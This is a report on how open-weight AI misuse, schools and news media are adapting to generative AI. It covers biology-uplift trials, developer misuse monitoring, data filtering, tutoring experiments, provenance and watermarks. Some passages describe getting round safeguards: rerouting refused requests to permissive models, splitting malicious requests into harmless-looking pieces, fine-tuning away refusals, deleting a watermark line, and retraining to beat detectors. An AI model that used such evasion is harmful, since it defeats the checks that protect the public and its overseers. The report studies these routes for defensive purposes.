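
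The result depends heavily on what the new model is compared with. Suppose a novice completes some laboratory task 10% of the time with a search engine, 14% with an open-weight model that is already online, and 15% with a new one. Publishing the new model adds five percentage points to the novice's success rate compared with the search engine, but only one compared with the older model, which nobody can withdraw.

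Kapoor and colleagues checked seven earlier studies of misuse against these steps and found six of them incomplete. An incomplete study's conclusion may still be right, but the study alone doesn't show that open models increased the danger. The method also can't determine whether a model should be released, because it leaves out the benefits and any danger that nobody has thought of.

The middle column below follows their analysis of sexual images made without the subject's consent. The right-hand column applies the same steps to biology.

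| Step | Sexual images of real people | Help with making a known virus |
|---|---|---|
| Threat | Someone makes fake images of an acquaintance or a celebrity | A novice with little laboratory experience tries to make a dangerous virus |
| Risk without open models | Photoshop and face-swapping tools; one Telegram bot made over 100,000 sexualised images of women | Much of the information is online, but few novices have the practical skill |
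| Existing defences | Platforms remove images, and a nonprofit coordinates takedowns | Some DNA suppliers screen orders |
| Added risk | Considerable | Small in the best trial, which used older models |
| Ease of defending | Hard, because the models run on laptops and phones | Hard once a virus spreads, easier while the novice still needs materials |
| Main uncertainty | How many images never come to light | How much more today's models help |

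### Sexual abuse imagery

Each fake picture of a person takes skill and time to make in Photoshop. Open image models made such pictures much easier to produce, because one person can adapt a model to a particular victim and share it with unskilled people, who can use it without any company's filters.

The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British charity that finds child sexual abuse material and works to get it removed, identified 3,440 AI-generated videos in 2025, up from 13 in 2024, according to The Independent's *Criminals using AI to create ‘frightening’ number of child sexual abuse videos* (2026). It identified 6,310 AI-generated images in the first half of 2026, compared with 4,512 in all of 2025, according to Pandey's *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Images Surge 40%* (2026). That is 2.8 times as many per month.

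These totals show how fast the problem is growing, but they don't separate open models from closed ones. Closed services have failed too. X restricted its chatbot Grok after reports that users could tell it to sexualise pictures of women and children.

Open image models have together made abuse much easier, but one more model of the same quality adds little danger because the older ones remain in use. A new model adds more if it can do something they can't, such as produce realistic video with sound. Kapoor and colleagues consider it generally unfeasible to stop the spread of models already in circulation. They recommend cracking down on the distribution of abusive images and of models adapted specifically to make them.

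### Novices in a laboratory

Researchers test whether models help people do the laboratory work needed to make biological weapons, because they can't measure the danger by counting attacks. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest public experiment, a randomised trial from the summer of 2025. Over eight weeks, 153 people with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, worked independently in a real laboratory. The trial randomly assigned 77 of them to have access to the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI as well as the internet, and the other 76 to have only the internet.

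The participants attempted five tasks that together resemble building a virus from its genetic sequence. Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the three central tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%), a difference that could easily be due to chance. People with AI succeeded more often at growing cells (69% compared with 55%). For 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that the researchers tracked, more people with AI than without it reached the step.

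Combining all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimate that AI made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, which would raise a 10% chance to 14%. The plausible range runs from 0.74, which would mean AI made success less likely, to 2.62. The models often supplied wrong DNA sequences, and both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single model. A novice can probably learn to handle cells more easily by watching someone than by reading instructions.

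The trial can't rule out a substantial effect, because so few people finished that it had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The trial was also easier than a real attempt, since participants didn't have to obtain materials or set up a laboratory.

The models in the trial are also out of date. They ran without safety classifiers, so the trial is a reasonable guide to an unguarded open-weight model of the same strength. But open-weight models are only a few months behind closed ones, so people can now download models at least as strong as those tested.

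More recently, SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological risks, reviewed Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. It judged the risk of a catastrophe involving known kinds of chemical or biological weapon "very low but not negligible", according to the Center for AI Safety's *Internal Models Escape OpenAI and Anthropic*. For new kinds of weapon, it judged the risk low but substantially uncertain. These are expert judgements about a closed model, so they can't replace a new trial with the strongest open-weight models.

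### What a closed developer can see

Closed models help criminals too, but the developers can sometimes detect the misuse. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. One group, probably Russian spies, stole data from Ukrainian officials and drone makers. Another, in Yemen, used Claude to write guidance software for rockets. Because the requests passed through Anthropic's service, the company could link accounts, ban them, improve its filters and warn the authorities.

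Five cases involved biology. According to CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons*, the users were working scientists, and Anthropic said it couldn't assert that they intended harm. One user asked for help with a grant application to study how the chikungunya virus could spread more easily and evade the immune system. Singh (2026), in *Anthropic says it blocked AI use linked to biological weapons research*, reports that a classifier blocked the request in May 2026. But the request had come through an intermediary platform that rerouted requests to more permissive models when Claude refused them. After Anthropic banned the accounts, the operator got back in with new identities.

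Users also disguise what they are doing. One Iranian group developing malware had nine out of ten openly malicious requests refused, but had more success after splitting the work into harmless-looking pieces.

Banning an account also can't undo work the model has already done. A consultant in Mali used Claude to help build a surveillance system covering about 25 million SIM cards for the state intelligence service. Anthropic banned the account, but the finished system runs on language models installed on local computers, so it kept working.

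Anthropic can study misuse of Claude because it sees the requests, and it benefits from showing that monitoring works. The developer of a downloaded model usually learns of misuse only if someone else finds traces, as happened after the attacks on South Korean banks. Reports like Anthropic's therefore don't show whether closed models cause more harm than open ones, and the lack of similar reports about open-weight models is not evidence that criminals avoid them.

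### Testing a deliberately dangerous version

Anyone who downloads a model can cheaply remove the safeguards its developer trained into it. A developer that tests only the version it plans to publish will therefore underestimate the danger.

Before OpenAI published gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, its researchers tried to make the model as dangerous as they could in biology and hacking. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) assumes an attacker with technical experts and millions of dollars' worth of computing power, but unable to build such a model from scratch. The researchers used OpenAI's own training methods to stop the model refusing requests, improve its use of the web for biology questions and train it on hacking exercises.

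The modified model scored below o3, a closed OpenAI model, on nearly every test. OpenAI had rated o3 below "High", the level at which a model could give novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. On most biology tests, another open-weight model already did about as well as gpt-oss. In hacking, the modified model completed none of five simulated network attacks without hints. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company's safety advisers agreed that the modified model had not reached "High" in either field.

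Such a test can only show the minimum danger a model poses, because attackers may later find better data, tools or training methods. Most of the hacking failures came from general weaknesses, such as managing time badly and giving up too soon, which developers were trying to fix in all their models. Z.ai improved GLM-5.2 into GLM-5.3, which shows how much new training can add to published weights.

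Small increases in risk also add up. In the earlier example, ten releases that each add one percentage point would raise the novice's chance from 14% to 24%, even though each developer could truthfully call its contribution small. Wallace and colleagues therefore advise developers to consider absolute danger as well as marginal risk. For a regulator, that would mean setting a level of ability above which nobody may publish weights, even if a rival's model is almost as capable.

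### Leaving dangerous knowledge out

A developer can also try to keep a model from learning dangerous facts, rather than removing them afterwards. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) notes that current methods for making a finished model "unlearn" such facts fail after a little further training.

In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues trained several models from scratch with 6.9 billion weights each, some on ordinary data and others on filtered data. Their strict filter removed every document containing at least two terms common in texts on dangerous biology, about 8% of the documents used in pre-training. A gentler version used a small classifier to recheck the flagged documents from the last stage of training and kept those classified as harmless. The filtering used less than 1% of the computing power needed for training.

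The filtered models did much worse than the others on questions related to biological weapons, but just as well on unrelated subjects. They also resisted relearning the material during 10,000 steps of retraining on about 300 million tokens of relevant text. Earlier safeguards had failed within several hundred steps or fewer.

O'Brien and colleagues admit that this isn't much retraining for a determined attacker. They expect good training material to be harder to get than computing power, because the relatively harmless data and tests they used as a substitute cost more than $200,000 to produce.

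The known weakness of filtering is that a model can still use information it is given after training. When O'Brien and colleagues gave filtered models a passage containing the answer to a question, the models could use it, so an attacker could make up for some of the missing knowledge with a search tool. The researchers reply that a person who can find the passage could also read it without the model. That argument is weaker for a capable AI agent, which might find and combine hundreds of papers that a novice wouldn't understand.

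Filtering also has to be thorough. When OpenAI trained gpt-oss, it filtered out some hazardous material and also reduced several biology datasets by about half. Wallace and colleagues found that the model still did about as well in biology as o4-mini, a similar OpenAI model trained without that reduction. The remaining texts probably still contained most of the important facts.

### Putting dangerous knowledge in a removable part

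A filtered model is less useful to vaccine researchers, and training a second, unfiltered model for them would be very expensive. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to get both models from one training run. It is by the research company AE Studio, in collaboration with Anthropic.

One method adds small groups of artificial neurons to each layer of the network, one group for each sensitive subject. When the model trains on a virology text, the virology group always learns from it, while the rest of the network learns from it only some of the time. Specialised knowledge therefore collects mostly in that group, which the developer can delete after training. A vetted laboratory could use the complete model, while the public downloaded a version without the virology group. The developer would have to delete the group before releasing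 the public version, not just switch it off, because anyone with the weights could turn it back on.

Roland and colleagues tested this on a model with 800 million weights and four subjects: virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and a rare programming language that stood in for specialised code. Deleting the group for a subject removed about as much ability in it as leaving that subject's texts out of training, with little effect on general performance. Since each of the four groups can be kept or deleted, one training run produces 16 versions of the model, while filtering would need 16 runs. The method also separated the subjects better than filtering did when half the training data had no labels, which matters because nobody can label the whole internet accurately.

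But the experiments were far from the conditions of a real release. The researchers measured how well a model predicted the next word in a virology text, not how much it could help someone in a laboratory. Their retraining attack used about half a million tokens, roughly a six-hundredth of what O'Brien and colleagues used, and they expect a stronger attack to recover some of the knowledge. Their largest model, with 5 billion weights, was far smaller than Kimi K3. Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* says the company has not used the method in any of its products and isn't sure it ever will. In his reply to the open-weights letter, Amodei nevertheless mentioned this research as a possible way to make open-weight models safer.

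### Whether filtering can work for hacking

Filtering seems to work for dangerous biology because the precise facts appear in only a small share of documents. O'Brien and colleagues suspect it works much less well for general tendencies, such as producing insulting text, which don't depend on precise knowledge.

Hacking lies somewhere between the two. Some of it is specific knowledge, such as how a particular flaw works, but much of it is programming, planning and persistence, which customers also want from a model. gpt-oss failed more from a lack of these general skills than from a lack of knowledge about attacks, which supports this view. Removing every text about hacking from the training data would leave the general skills in place, and a model with them could learn to attack through practice or look up what it needs.

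The experiment by Roland and colleagues isolated knowledge from cybersecurity papers, but it doesn't settle whether dangerous abilities can be isolated too, because predicting the wording of a paper is very different from breaking into a network. Anthropic accepts that some dangerous abilities may be so entangled with general knowledge that no method can separate them cleanly.

In cybersecurity, even a successful filter would also hinder defenders. A model that knew nothing about attacks would have been of little use to Hugging Face when it needed to reconstruct one. In virology, far fewer users need the dangerous details, and a developer could give those users a separate version. Filtering is therefore a promising condition for releasing a model that knows a lot of biology, but developers of a model that is good at hacking have to rely more on tests and on the timing of the release.

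### Releasing a model in stages

In a staged release, a developer might first give the model to its own staff and selected testers, then offer it to customers as a service, and publish the weights last. At each earlier stage, the developer can look for misuse and for abilities its tests missed, and stop the release if it finds something serious. Defenders also get time to prepare, as Anthropic's partners did with Claude Mythos.

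A developer that plans to publish weights could first run the model as a service for a few months and watch for the kinds of misuse Anthropic has documented. This would produce evidence from real users, which neither a laboratory trial nor a simulated attack can provide. But finding little misuse during the trial would be weak evidence of safety, because attackers who know that the weights are coming have good reason to wait for the release, when nobody can monitor them.

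The early stages can also end sooner than the developer intends, as they did when Meta's LLaMA leaked in 2023. Kapoor and colleagues cite the leak to show how hard it is to restrict who uses a model once its weights leave the company. A developer can reduce the risk by letting testers use the model only through the developer's servers until the final stage, though the weights could still be stolen.

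Commercial pressure to release the weights in the final stage grows once customers expect them. A developer should therefore decide in advance which findings would make it keep the weights private.

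## How schools and universities have adapted

OpenAI released ChatGPT to the public in late 2022, partway through the school year, without a staged release that would have given schools time to prepare. Students could use it on their homework the same day. Students' unsupervised written work, like tailored job applications, soon stopped being good evidence of skill. Essays written in an exam hall and conversations with a teacher are still good evidence of what a student can do.

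Teachers also set essays and problems because students learn by doing them. A student who has a model do the work misses that practice, and a supervised exam at the end of the year only shows what the student did not learn.

### Who uses it, and for what

*Student Generative AI Survey 2026* (Stephenson and Armstrong, 2026) found that 94% of 1,054 British undergraduates used generative AI for assessed work, up from just over half two years earlier. Most of this need not be cheating, as the most common uses were explaining a concept (61%) and summarising an article (49%). The share who had put AI-generated text directly into assessed work rose from 3% in 2024 to 12% in 2026.

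In the United States, Dartmouth (2026) surveyed 1,003 college students in September. Only 8% said they copied AI text with little editing, but 50% thought their peers did. The true figure is probably between the two, since students have reason to under-report their own copying and mostly can't see anyone else's. The suspicion itself does harm, since 70% said AI had made take-home work unfair and 39% felt they had to use it because others did.

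Estimates of how many American teenagers use AI for schoolwork vary with the question asked. RAND found that 49% used it for homework in May 2026, up from 40% a year earlier (EdexLive, *AI use among school students rises, but higher-income families are pulling ahead*). A Common Sense Media survey that spring found that 70% used it for schoolwork (Langreo and Baker, 2026, *How Teens Are Using AI*). Only one in ten told the Pew Research Center that they did all or most of their schoolwork with a chatbot's help (Prothero, 2026, *Are Teens Just Using AI to Cheat?*).

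### Catching it

In a 2024 study, Peter Scarfe and colleagues at the University of Reading tested whether markers could spot exam answers written by AI. They submitted unedited GPT-4 answers to unsupervised online exams under the names of 33 invented psychology students. The markers, who didn't know about the test, failed to flag 94% of the AI scripts and graded them, on average, about half a grade boundary higher than those of real students. The study covered only one subject at one university, but newer, better models are unlikely to have made AI answers easier to spot.

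An AI detector produces only a probability, which an innocent student can't easily disprove, whereas plagiarism software can point to the page a student copied. False flags also make up a larger share of the total when fewer students use AI. A detector might catch 80% of AI essays and wrongly flag 1% of human ones. If 120 of 1,000 essays are by AI, it would flag 96 of those and about 9 human ones, so roughly one flag in twelve would be false. If only 20 are by AI, it would flag 16 of those and about 10 human ones, so more than a third of the flags would be false.

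In the British survey, 42% of students said the risk of being accused of cheating made them less likely to use AI, down from 53% a year earlier. Some who said they never used it for essays still worried, and one described avoiding certain words in case they looked artificial. Relying on detectors can therefore change how honest students write, while careful cheats can still avoid detection by rewording the text.

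### Learning with and without the tool

The best-known experiment on learning took place at a large Turkish high school in autumn 2023. Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2024), in *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, divided nearly 1,000 mathematics students into three groups. After a lesson from their teacher, one group practised with textbooks and notes, another with an ordinary GPT-4 chat, and a third with a version called GPT Tutor that gave hints. All the students then took an exam on the same kinds of problem without laptops or notes.

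During practice, students with the ordinary chat scored 48% higher than the textbook group, and those with GPT Tutor scored 127% higher. On the exam, the GPT Tutor group scored about the same as the textbook group, but the ordinary-chat group scored 17% lower.

Kestin, Miller and colleagues (2024), in *AI Tutoring Outperforms Active Learning*, got a much better result at Harvard. Their 194 physics students learned one topic with an AI tutor one week and a different topic in class another week. Half used the tutor first and half attended class first, so each student's learning could be compared under both methods. The class was a strong comparison because experienced instructors taught it through group problems and feedback rather than lectures. Students learned more than twice as much with the tutor, in less time. But the experiment covered only two lessons, with able students, and can't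 show how much they remembered months later.

Later trials have used more students, longer periods or different designs. *One Click Away* (Oreopoulos and Low, 2026) studied Khanmigo, an AI tutor that coaches instead of giving answers, in remedial mathematics sessions over two years. *The Effects of Course-Integrated AI Tutoring on Student Performance and Engagement* (Liu, Sweet and colleagues, 2026) randomly assigned half of 30 university instructors to add an AI assistant to their courses. In *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025), by Google's LearnLM team and the tutoring company Eedi, human tutors checked every message before a pupil saw it. *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026) tested students after study sessions with or without AI. According to The Hechinger Report's *The quest to build a better AI tutor*, a University of Pennsylvania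 team gave Taiwanese students learning to program the same AI tutor, but software chose the next problem for half of them.

Several of the results are in standard deviations (SD), a measure of how widely scores vary. A gain of 0.1 SD would move a student from the middle of the class to about the 54th percentile, and a loss of 0.37 SD would move the same student to about the 36th.

| Trial | Students | Comparison | Result |
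|---|---|---|---|
| Oreopoulos and Low | 18 Tennessee middle schools | Khan Academy with Khanmigo, or usual remedial sessions | Up 0.06–0.08 SD over a school year |
| Liu and colleagues | 2,379 American undergraduates | Course with or without an AI assistant | Final grades down 0.37 SD between sections of the same course |
| *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* | 165 pupils in five British schools | AI checked by human tutors, or human tutors alone | 66.2% against 60.7% solved new kinds of problem |
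| *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* | College students | Study with or without AI | Test scores up 0.21 SD, fading later |
| The Hechinger Report | Nearly 800 Taiwanese high school students | AI tutor with adjusted or fixed problem order | Better final exam with adjusted order |

Two of the gains may be smaller than reported. In *Experimental Evidence*, students with AI access were also more likely to break the rules on the first test, so some of their improvement may not be learning. The other gain comes from a small trial in which Google and Eedi tested their own product.

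### Why the same kind of model helps and harms

The chat logs from Turkey explain most of the harm to students' learning there. *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning* (Dolan, 2026) reports that most students with the ordinary chat simply asked for the answer, which the model got right only 51% of the time. GPT Tutor had the correct solutions and instructions from teachers to give step-by-step hints, so its users had to attempt the problem. A current model would make far fewer mistakes, but students would get no better practice from copying its answers.

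Hints alone only prevented the harm. According to KQED, the Harvard tutor also led students through the same activities as the class, used feedback notes that Kestin had prepared for it, and encouraged them to try a problem before it revealed the answer. The Taiwanese result suggests that choosing what a student practises next matters as well as explaining it, since both groups had a tutor that withheld answers.

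A tutor of this kind works only if students use it, and many would rather be given the answer. In Tennessee, 96% of students tried Khanmigo, but the typical student wrote to it in only 17% of the sessions in which they made a mistake. The small gain was about what Khan Academy achieves without AI. *When Does AI Help Most With Tutoring?* (Langreo, 2026) reports worse figures for another AI tutor, which 40–47% of students left to work alone never opened. The strongest results it reports come from AI that advises human tutors.

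The university trial found a different problem. Students whose courses had the assistant participated much less in the course website, by 0.90 SD, and Liu and colleagues think it may have replaced activities that helped them learn. First-generation students seem to have lost the most. The Harvard tutor replaced a lesson with a carefully designed alternative, whereas this assistant was added to existing courses and drew students away from them.

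Students are poor judges of how much they learn with AI. In Turkey, students who used the ordinary chat thought they had learned as much as anyone else. In an experiment with medical students that Stephenson and Armstrong describe, those who practised diagnosis with AI but without a teacher's feedback were the least accurate and the most confident. Supervised exams give students a reason to learn, but they don't teach them how to practise. The Turkish students copied answers during practice even though the exam counted towards their grades.

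*The Evidence Base on AI in K-12* (2026), from Stanford's AI Hub for Education, found 52 studies that could show cause and effect, up from 20 in March. Using AI to support learning generally led to better results than using it to do the work, but neither had consistently good results, according to Education Week's *Is AI Good or Bad for Learning?* (2026). Only ten of the studies took place in American schools, so anyone setting rules there has little evidence to rely on.

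### Bans in schools

New York City blocked ChatGPT on school networks soon after its launch, then reversed course and set up an AI policy office, according to Education Week's *New York Restricts AI in Elementary and Middle Schools* (2026). In September 2026 the city imposed a one-year moratorium on generative AI for pupils up to eighth grade, except for some who need it to follow lessons. Together with new screen limits, the policy affects nearly 600,000 pupils, according to ConsumerAffairs' *New York City is putting the brakes on AI*. Up to 50,000 high school students may use five approved tools under a trained teacher's supervision. Los Angeles went further and blocked generative AI on student devices in every grade while it writes a policy, as The Korea Times' *AI banned for elementary, middle school students in NYC* (2026) reports.

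A ban requires little from a district, which mostly has to switch off software. In New York, more than 38 programs could lose their AI features. No one has measured the effect yet, and the city plans to spend the year studying the question. A ban also can't stop students from using AI on their phones at home, where they do their homework. It makes the most sense for young children, who do much of their work in front of a teacher and are still learning the skills a model would replace.

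Jean-Claude Brizard, who runs the education nonprofit Digital Promise, objects that richer families will teach their children to use AI anyway. RAND's figures partly support him. In 2026, 57% of teenagers from families earning at least $150,000 used AI for homework, compared with 43% from families earning under $50,000. The difference had not been statistically significant a year earlier. Whether this gap harms poorer students depends on how richer students use AI. If richer students mostly ask it for answers, poorer students may be better off using it less.

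### Supervised and oral exams

In 1893, Princeton began letting students take exams unsupervised, relying on a pledge and on students to report one another. From July 2026, it requires supervision at every in-person exam. Michael Gordin, the dean of the college, argued that AI on a small device makes cheating easier to do and harder for classmates to see, according to WHYY's *Princeton ends century-old tradition of unsupervised exams amid AI concerns*. He also blamed social media, where students feared being exposed if they reported someone.

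The old system caught very few people. *Princeton University Had This Rule for 133 Years* (Shibu, 2026) reports a 2025 poll of more than 500 seniors in which nearly 30% admitted cheating at some point and about 45% knew of a violation they hadn't reported, but only 0.4% had ever turned in a classmate. The honour committee handled about 60 cases in a year. These figures cover all cheating, so they can't show how much AI added to it. The new rule is too recent to have results, and students can still look at a phone in the toilet.

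A few staff can supervise hundreds of students taking a written exam in one room. Oral exams are harder to fake but take much more staff time. In a course of 300 students, a 20-minute oral exam with two examiners for each student takes 200 hours of staff time, or five working weeks for one person. A seminar of 15 needs only 10 hours, so switching to oral exams is easy for small courses but mostly impractical for large ones.

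### Two lanes in Sydney

Most universities don't have the resources to supervise every assessment, and the University of Sydney no longer tries to. It is moving all its assessments into two categories. Secure assessments take place in person under supervision, and the examiner decides whether students may use AI. Open assessments are unsupervised. Students may use any helpful tool in them, and teachers may not forbid or limit AI.

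The last rule, which allows AI in take-home work, is unusual. It follows from the failure of detection, because a ban that teachers can't enforce holds back only the students who obey it. Most assessments are open, and students do them to practise and get feedback. According to the University of Sydney's *Two parallel lanes*, universities can still set written assignments, but if they need proof that a student can write and think critically unaided, they have to use a secure format such as an oral exam.

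Sydney's policy is much better at verifying what students have learned than at ensuring that they practise. Open assignments come with guidance on using AI well, but a student can still ask for the finished essay, as most of the Turkish students asked for the answer. Sydney is counting on a later secure assessment to make students want to learn. The Turkish students took their exam the same morning or afternoon as the practice, so they had no time to discover that copying hadn't helped them learn. Students have more chances to find this out over a whole degree, though their first bad result may come late.

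Australia's regulator, TEQSA, is pushing other universities in the same direction. It published principles in November 2023, followed by *Enacting assessment reform in a time of artificial intelligence* (2025), which offers universities three routes: checking learning across a whole degree, checking it in every subject, or combining the two. According to Future Campus' *TEQSA signals end to tolerance of AI assessment inertia*, the 2025 guidance assumes that nobody can dismiss or destroy AI, so universities have to design around it. The Australian Catholic University's *Rethinking assessment in the age of GenAI* describes the university's own two-lane model, in which supervision can also be online or automated.

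The cost of supervised assessment depends largely on whether a university supervises every subject or only certain points in the degree. If a university has 10,000 students and each degree has 24 subjects, supervising one assessment per subject means 240,000 sittings over the length of the degree, while checking each student at six points means 60,000. The second approach costs less, but it leaves longer gaps in which a student can fall behind unnoticed, and it requires departments to agree on what the checks should cover.

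British universities have no single plan, but they have changed quickly. In the 2026 survey, 65% of students said assessment had changed a lot in response to AI, up from 56% a year earlier. These figures don't show whether the new assessments work. That would require comparing what graduates can do unaided before and after a reform, and most of these reforms are only a year or two old.

### Teaching with AI

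Banning AI tools would prepare students poorly for jobs in which employers expect them to use AI, and many institutions now provide the tools. The share of British students whose university gives them AI tools rose from 9% in 2024 to 38% in 2026. Teaching has lagged behind. Although 68% of students consider AI skills essential, only 48% say staff help them develop these skills for their careers. New York's high school students will get two 45-minute lessons a year, which will cost little but provide very little teaching.

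AI tools for teachers may be a safer use of money than AI tools for pupils. In the Google and Eedi trial, tutors approved about three-quarters of the model's messages with almost no changes. If checking a message takes less time than writing one, a tutor could help more pupils at once. AI can also give students more and better feedback, although at least one study in the Stanford review found that teachers' use of AI reduced students' motivation and confidence.

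### Slower than the models, but not dependent on them

Education has changed more slowly than the technology. Australia's regulator took a year to publish principles and almost three years to explain how to carry them out, and Princeton took three and a half years to introduce exam supervision. Open-weight models now match the best closed ones within months. Research is also slow, and the Turkish and Harvard experiments, still among the most cited, both tested models from 2023.

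Limits on frontier development would have done little to protect schools. The pause requested in the 2023 open letter would have covered only systems more powerful than GPT-4, but markers at Reading mistook GPT-4's work for students' own, and its use hurt exam results in Turkey. At Mozilla's estimated price for output of GPT-4's quality, a 2,000-word essay now costs about a tenth of a cent. Students can also download a model that writes a passable essay. Governments would have had to act before ChatGPT's release to protect the take-home essay, and few people outside the field were asking them to do so then.

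A slowdown in AI development could still help universities that supervise exams online by giving them time to change. They are more exposed to better AI agents than universities that hold pen-and-paper exams in person. Pen-and-paper exams don't need updating when a new model appears, as long as students can't use AI during the exam.

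## How news media, platforms and publishers have adapted

News media, platforms and publishers have to judge work they didn't see being made. A university can hold supervised exams without AI, but a newspaper can't supervise the strangers who send it pictures, and a music service can't watch people compose. Generative AI has given these organizations three separate problems: people may believe false material, people may dismiss true material as fake, and editors may receive more submissions than they can read, even if none are meant to deceive.

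*The Liar's Dividend* (Schiff, Schiff and Bueno, 2024) reports five experiments, with more than 15,000 American adults, on how much politicians gain by calling true stories fake. Participants learned of a politician's scandal and then read the politician's claim that the story was misinformation. The claim won back some support when the scandal was presented in text, but mostly not when it was presented on video. The experiments ran from 2020 to 2022, before people could make convincing fake video at home, so video may be weaker proof now.

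### Signed records, watermarks and detectors

A signed provenance record helps a photographer show that a picture is genuine. The leading standard is C2PA, named after the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity, which Adobe, Microsoft, the BBC and other organisations founded in 2021. When a C2PA camera takes a photograph, it computes a hash, a short code that changes if anyone alters the picture. It adds details such as the time and the device, then signs everything with a secret key. Editing software adds a signed entry for each change. A reader's software can check the signatures and recompute the hash to see whether anyone has changed the picture since the last signature.

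A provenance record is data attached to the image file, so a screenshot loses it and many platforms strip it from uploads. Most genuine pictures never had one, so a missing record doesn't show that a picture is fake. A valid signature also doesn't show that the scene was real, since a camera will sign a photograph of a forged image on a screen. In 2025 Nikon revoked its certificates after a user made one of its cameras sign an image that a different camera had taken.

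A watermark is part of the content itself, so it can survive a screenshot. *A Watermark for Large Language Models* (Kirchenbauer et al., 2023) describes a method for text. The generator uses each word to divide the vocabulary into "green" and "red" words by a secret rule, then slightly favours green ones when choosing the next word. If the two groups are equal in size, a person writing 200 words would use about 100 green ones, with a standard deviation of √(200 × ½ × ½), or about 7. A text with 140 green words is more than five standard deviations above that average, which would almost never happen by chance.

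If someone rewrites half of that text, the count falls to about 120. About one in 350 human-written texts reaches that count by chance, so a platform that used 120 as its threshold would wrongly flag nearly 3,000 of every million human-written articles. Short comments are even harder to classify, because about 6% of human-written ones would have at least 14 green words out of 20, the same proportion as 140 out of 200.

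Watermarks for pictures and sound spread a faint pattern across the pixels or the recording. The generator adds the mark, so people who run an open-weight generator themselves can leave it out. Users of the image model Stable Diffusion, published in 2022, could turn off its watermark by deleting a line from the accompanying code. A developer can instead train the model's weights to produce the mark, but further training can remove it.

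Detectors work without the forger's cooperation. Developers train these models on human-made and AI-made examples to tell the two apart by statistical traces, such as odd regularities in the pixels. A detector may fail on output from a generator that was not covered in its training data, or after a platform compresses the file. A forger with an open-weight generator can retrain it, which changes the traces, or keep producing versions until one passes a public detector.

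### What labels do to belief

Platforms use these signals, and users' own declarations, to label material as AI-generated. Such labels usually make people trust the material less. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026) cites 13 experiments with more than 3,000 participants in which disclosing AI use reduced trust, whether or not people already suspected it. *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (2025) found that a nationally representative sample of British adults rated labeled content as less accurate. Whether the text argued for one side or presented both made no significant difference.

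Labelling news as AI-generated can reduce trust in accurate reporting. Altay and Gilardi (2024) showed headlines to nearly 5,000 people in the United States and Britain. The label "AI-generated" lowered a headline's perceived accuracy whether it was true or false, and even if a person had written it. The effect was a third as large as that of labelling a headline "false".

People may still be persuaded by something they trust less. Gallegos and colleagues (2025) gave 1,601 Americans AI-written messages about public policies. They told some participants that an expert AI had written the message, told others that a human expert had, and told the rest nothing about who wrote it. The messages moved opinions by almost 10 percentage points on average, and the labels made no significant difference to that effect. Unlike in the British study, the labels also didn't change how accurate people rated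 the messages, possibly because the AI was described as an expert.

Warnings on some items also lead people to give more credence to unlabelled ones, even after researchers explain the labelling policy, according to the research review in *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* (2026). This "implied truth effect" is a serious problem if honest companies label their output while forgers use downloaded models and don't. A platform that knows a clip is false should therefore label it as false. A label that names only the tool does less to correct the false belief and penalises honest users.

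### How persuasive chatbots are

In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, the largest study of AI persuasion in politics, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 76,977 British adults discuss a political issue with one of 19 models instructed to persuade them. Participants rated their agreement with a statement on a 100-point scale before and after the conversation, which lasted nine minutes on average. Those who talked to the most persuasive standard model, a March 2025 version of GPT-4o, moved 11.8 points further towards its position than people who had no such conversation. In a follow-up to an earlier GPT-4o experiment, 36% to 42% of the immediate effect remained a month later.

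The researchers also measured what made a model more persuasive.

| Change | Extra shift in opinion, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Conversation instead of a 200-word message | 2.9 with GPT-4o, 3.6 with GPT-4.5 |
| Picking the most persuasive of at least 12 draft replies, open-weight models | 2.3 |
| Telling the model to give facts and evidence | 2.3 |
| Ten times as much training computation | 1.6 |
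| Adapting the argument to the individual | 0.4 |

Limits on the largest models would do little to prevent political persuasion, because small models can also be made persuasive. Using software to pick the best draft raised the effect of Llama 3.1 8B, a small open-weight model, from about 6 points to 9, matching an August 2024 version of GPT-4o. But that software was itself a modified GPT-4o, so the experiment doesn't show that someone with only a laptop could do the same. The methods that made models more persuasive also made their claims less accurate.

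Shifts were smaller in a presidential race, where most people had already made up their minds. Lin and colleagues (2025) found that before the 2024 American election, a chatbot arguing for Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale, while one arguing for Donald Trump moved likely Harris voters 1.5 points towards him. In Canada and Poland, opposition voters shifted by about 10 points. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) found that AI was more persuasive than elite debaters, including four world champions.

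All these experiments provided an audience, which a real campaign would have to find for itself. If one voter in a thousand had such a conversation and moved 10 points, average opinion would move by 0.01 points. A company whose chatbot already has hundreds of millions of users could influence an election much more easily than a propagandist with a new account. Howard argues for open weights partly because of this danger.

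### Russian and Iranian campaigns

Influence campaigns used to have little success with AI. In 2024, The Record reported that none of the operations OpenAI had found scored above 2 on the six-level Breakout Scale, which measures how far a campaign spreads. Coverage in mainstream media brings a campaign to level 4, amplification by politicians or celebrities to 5, and a policy response or violence to 6.

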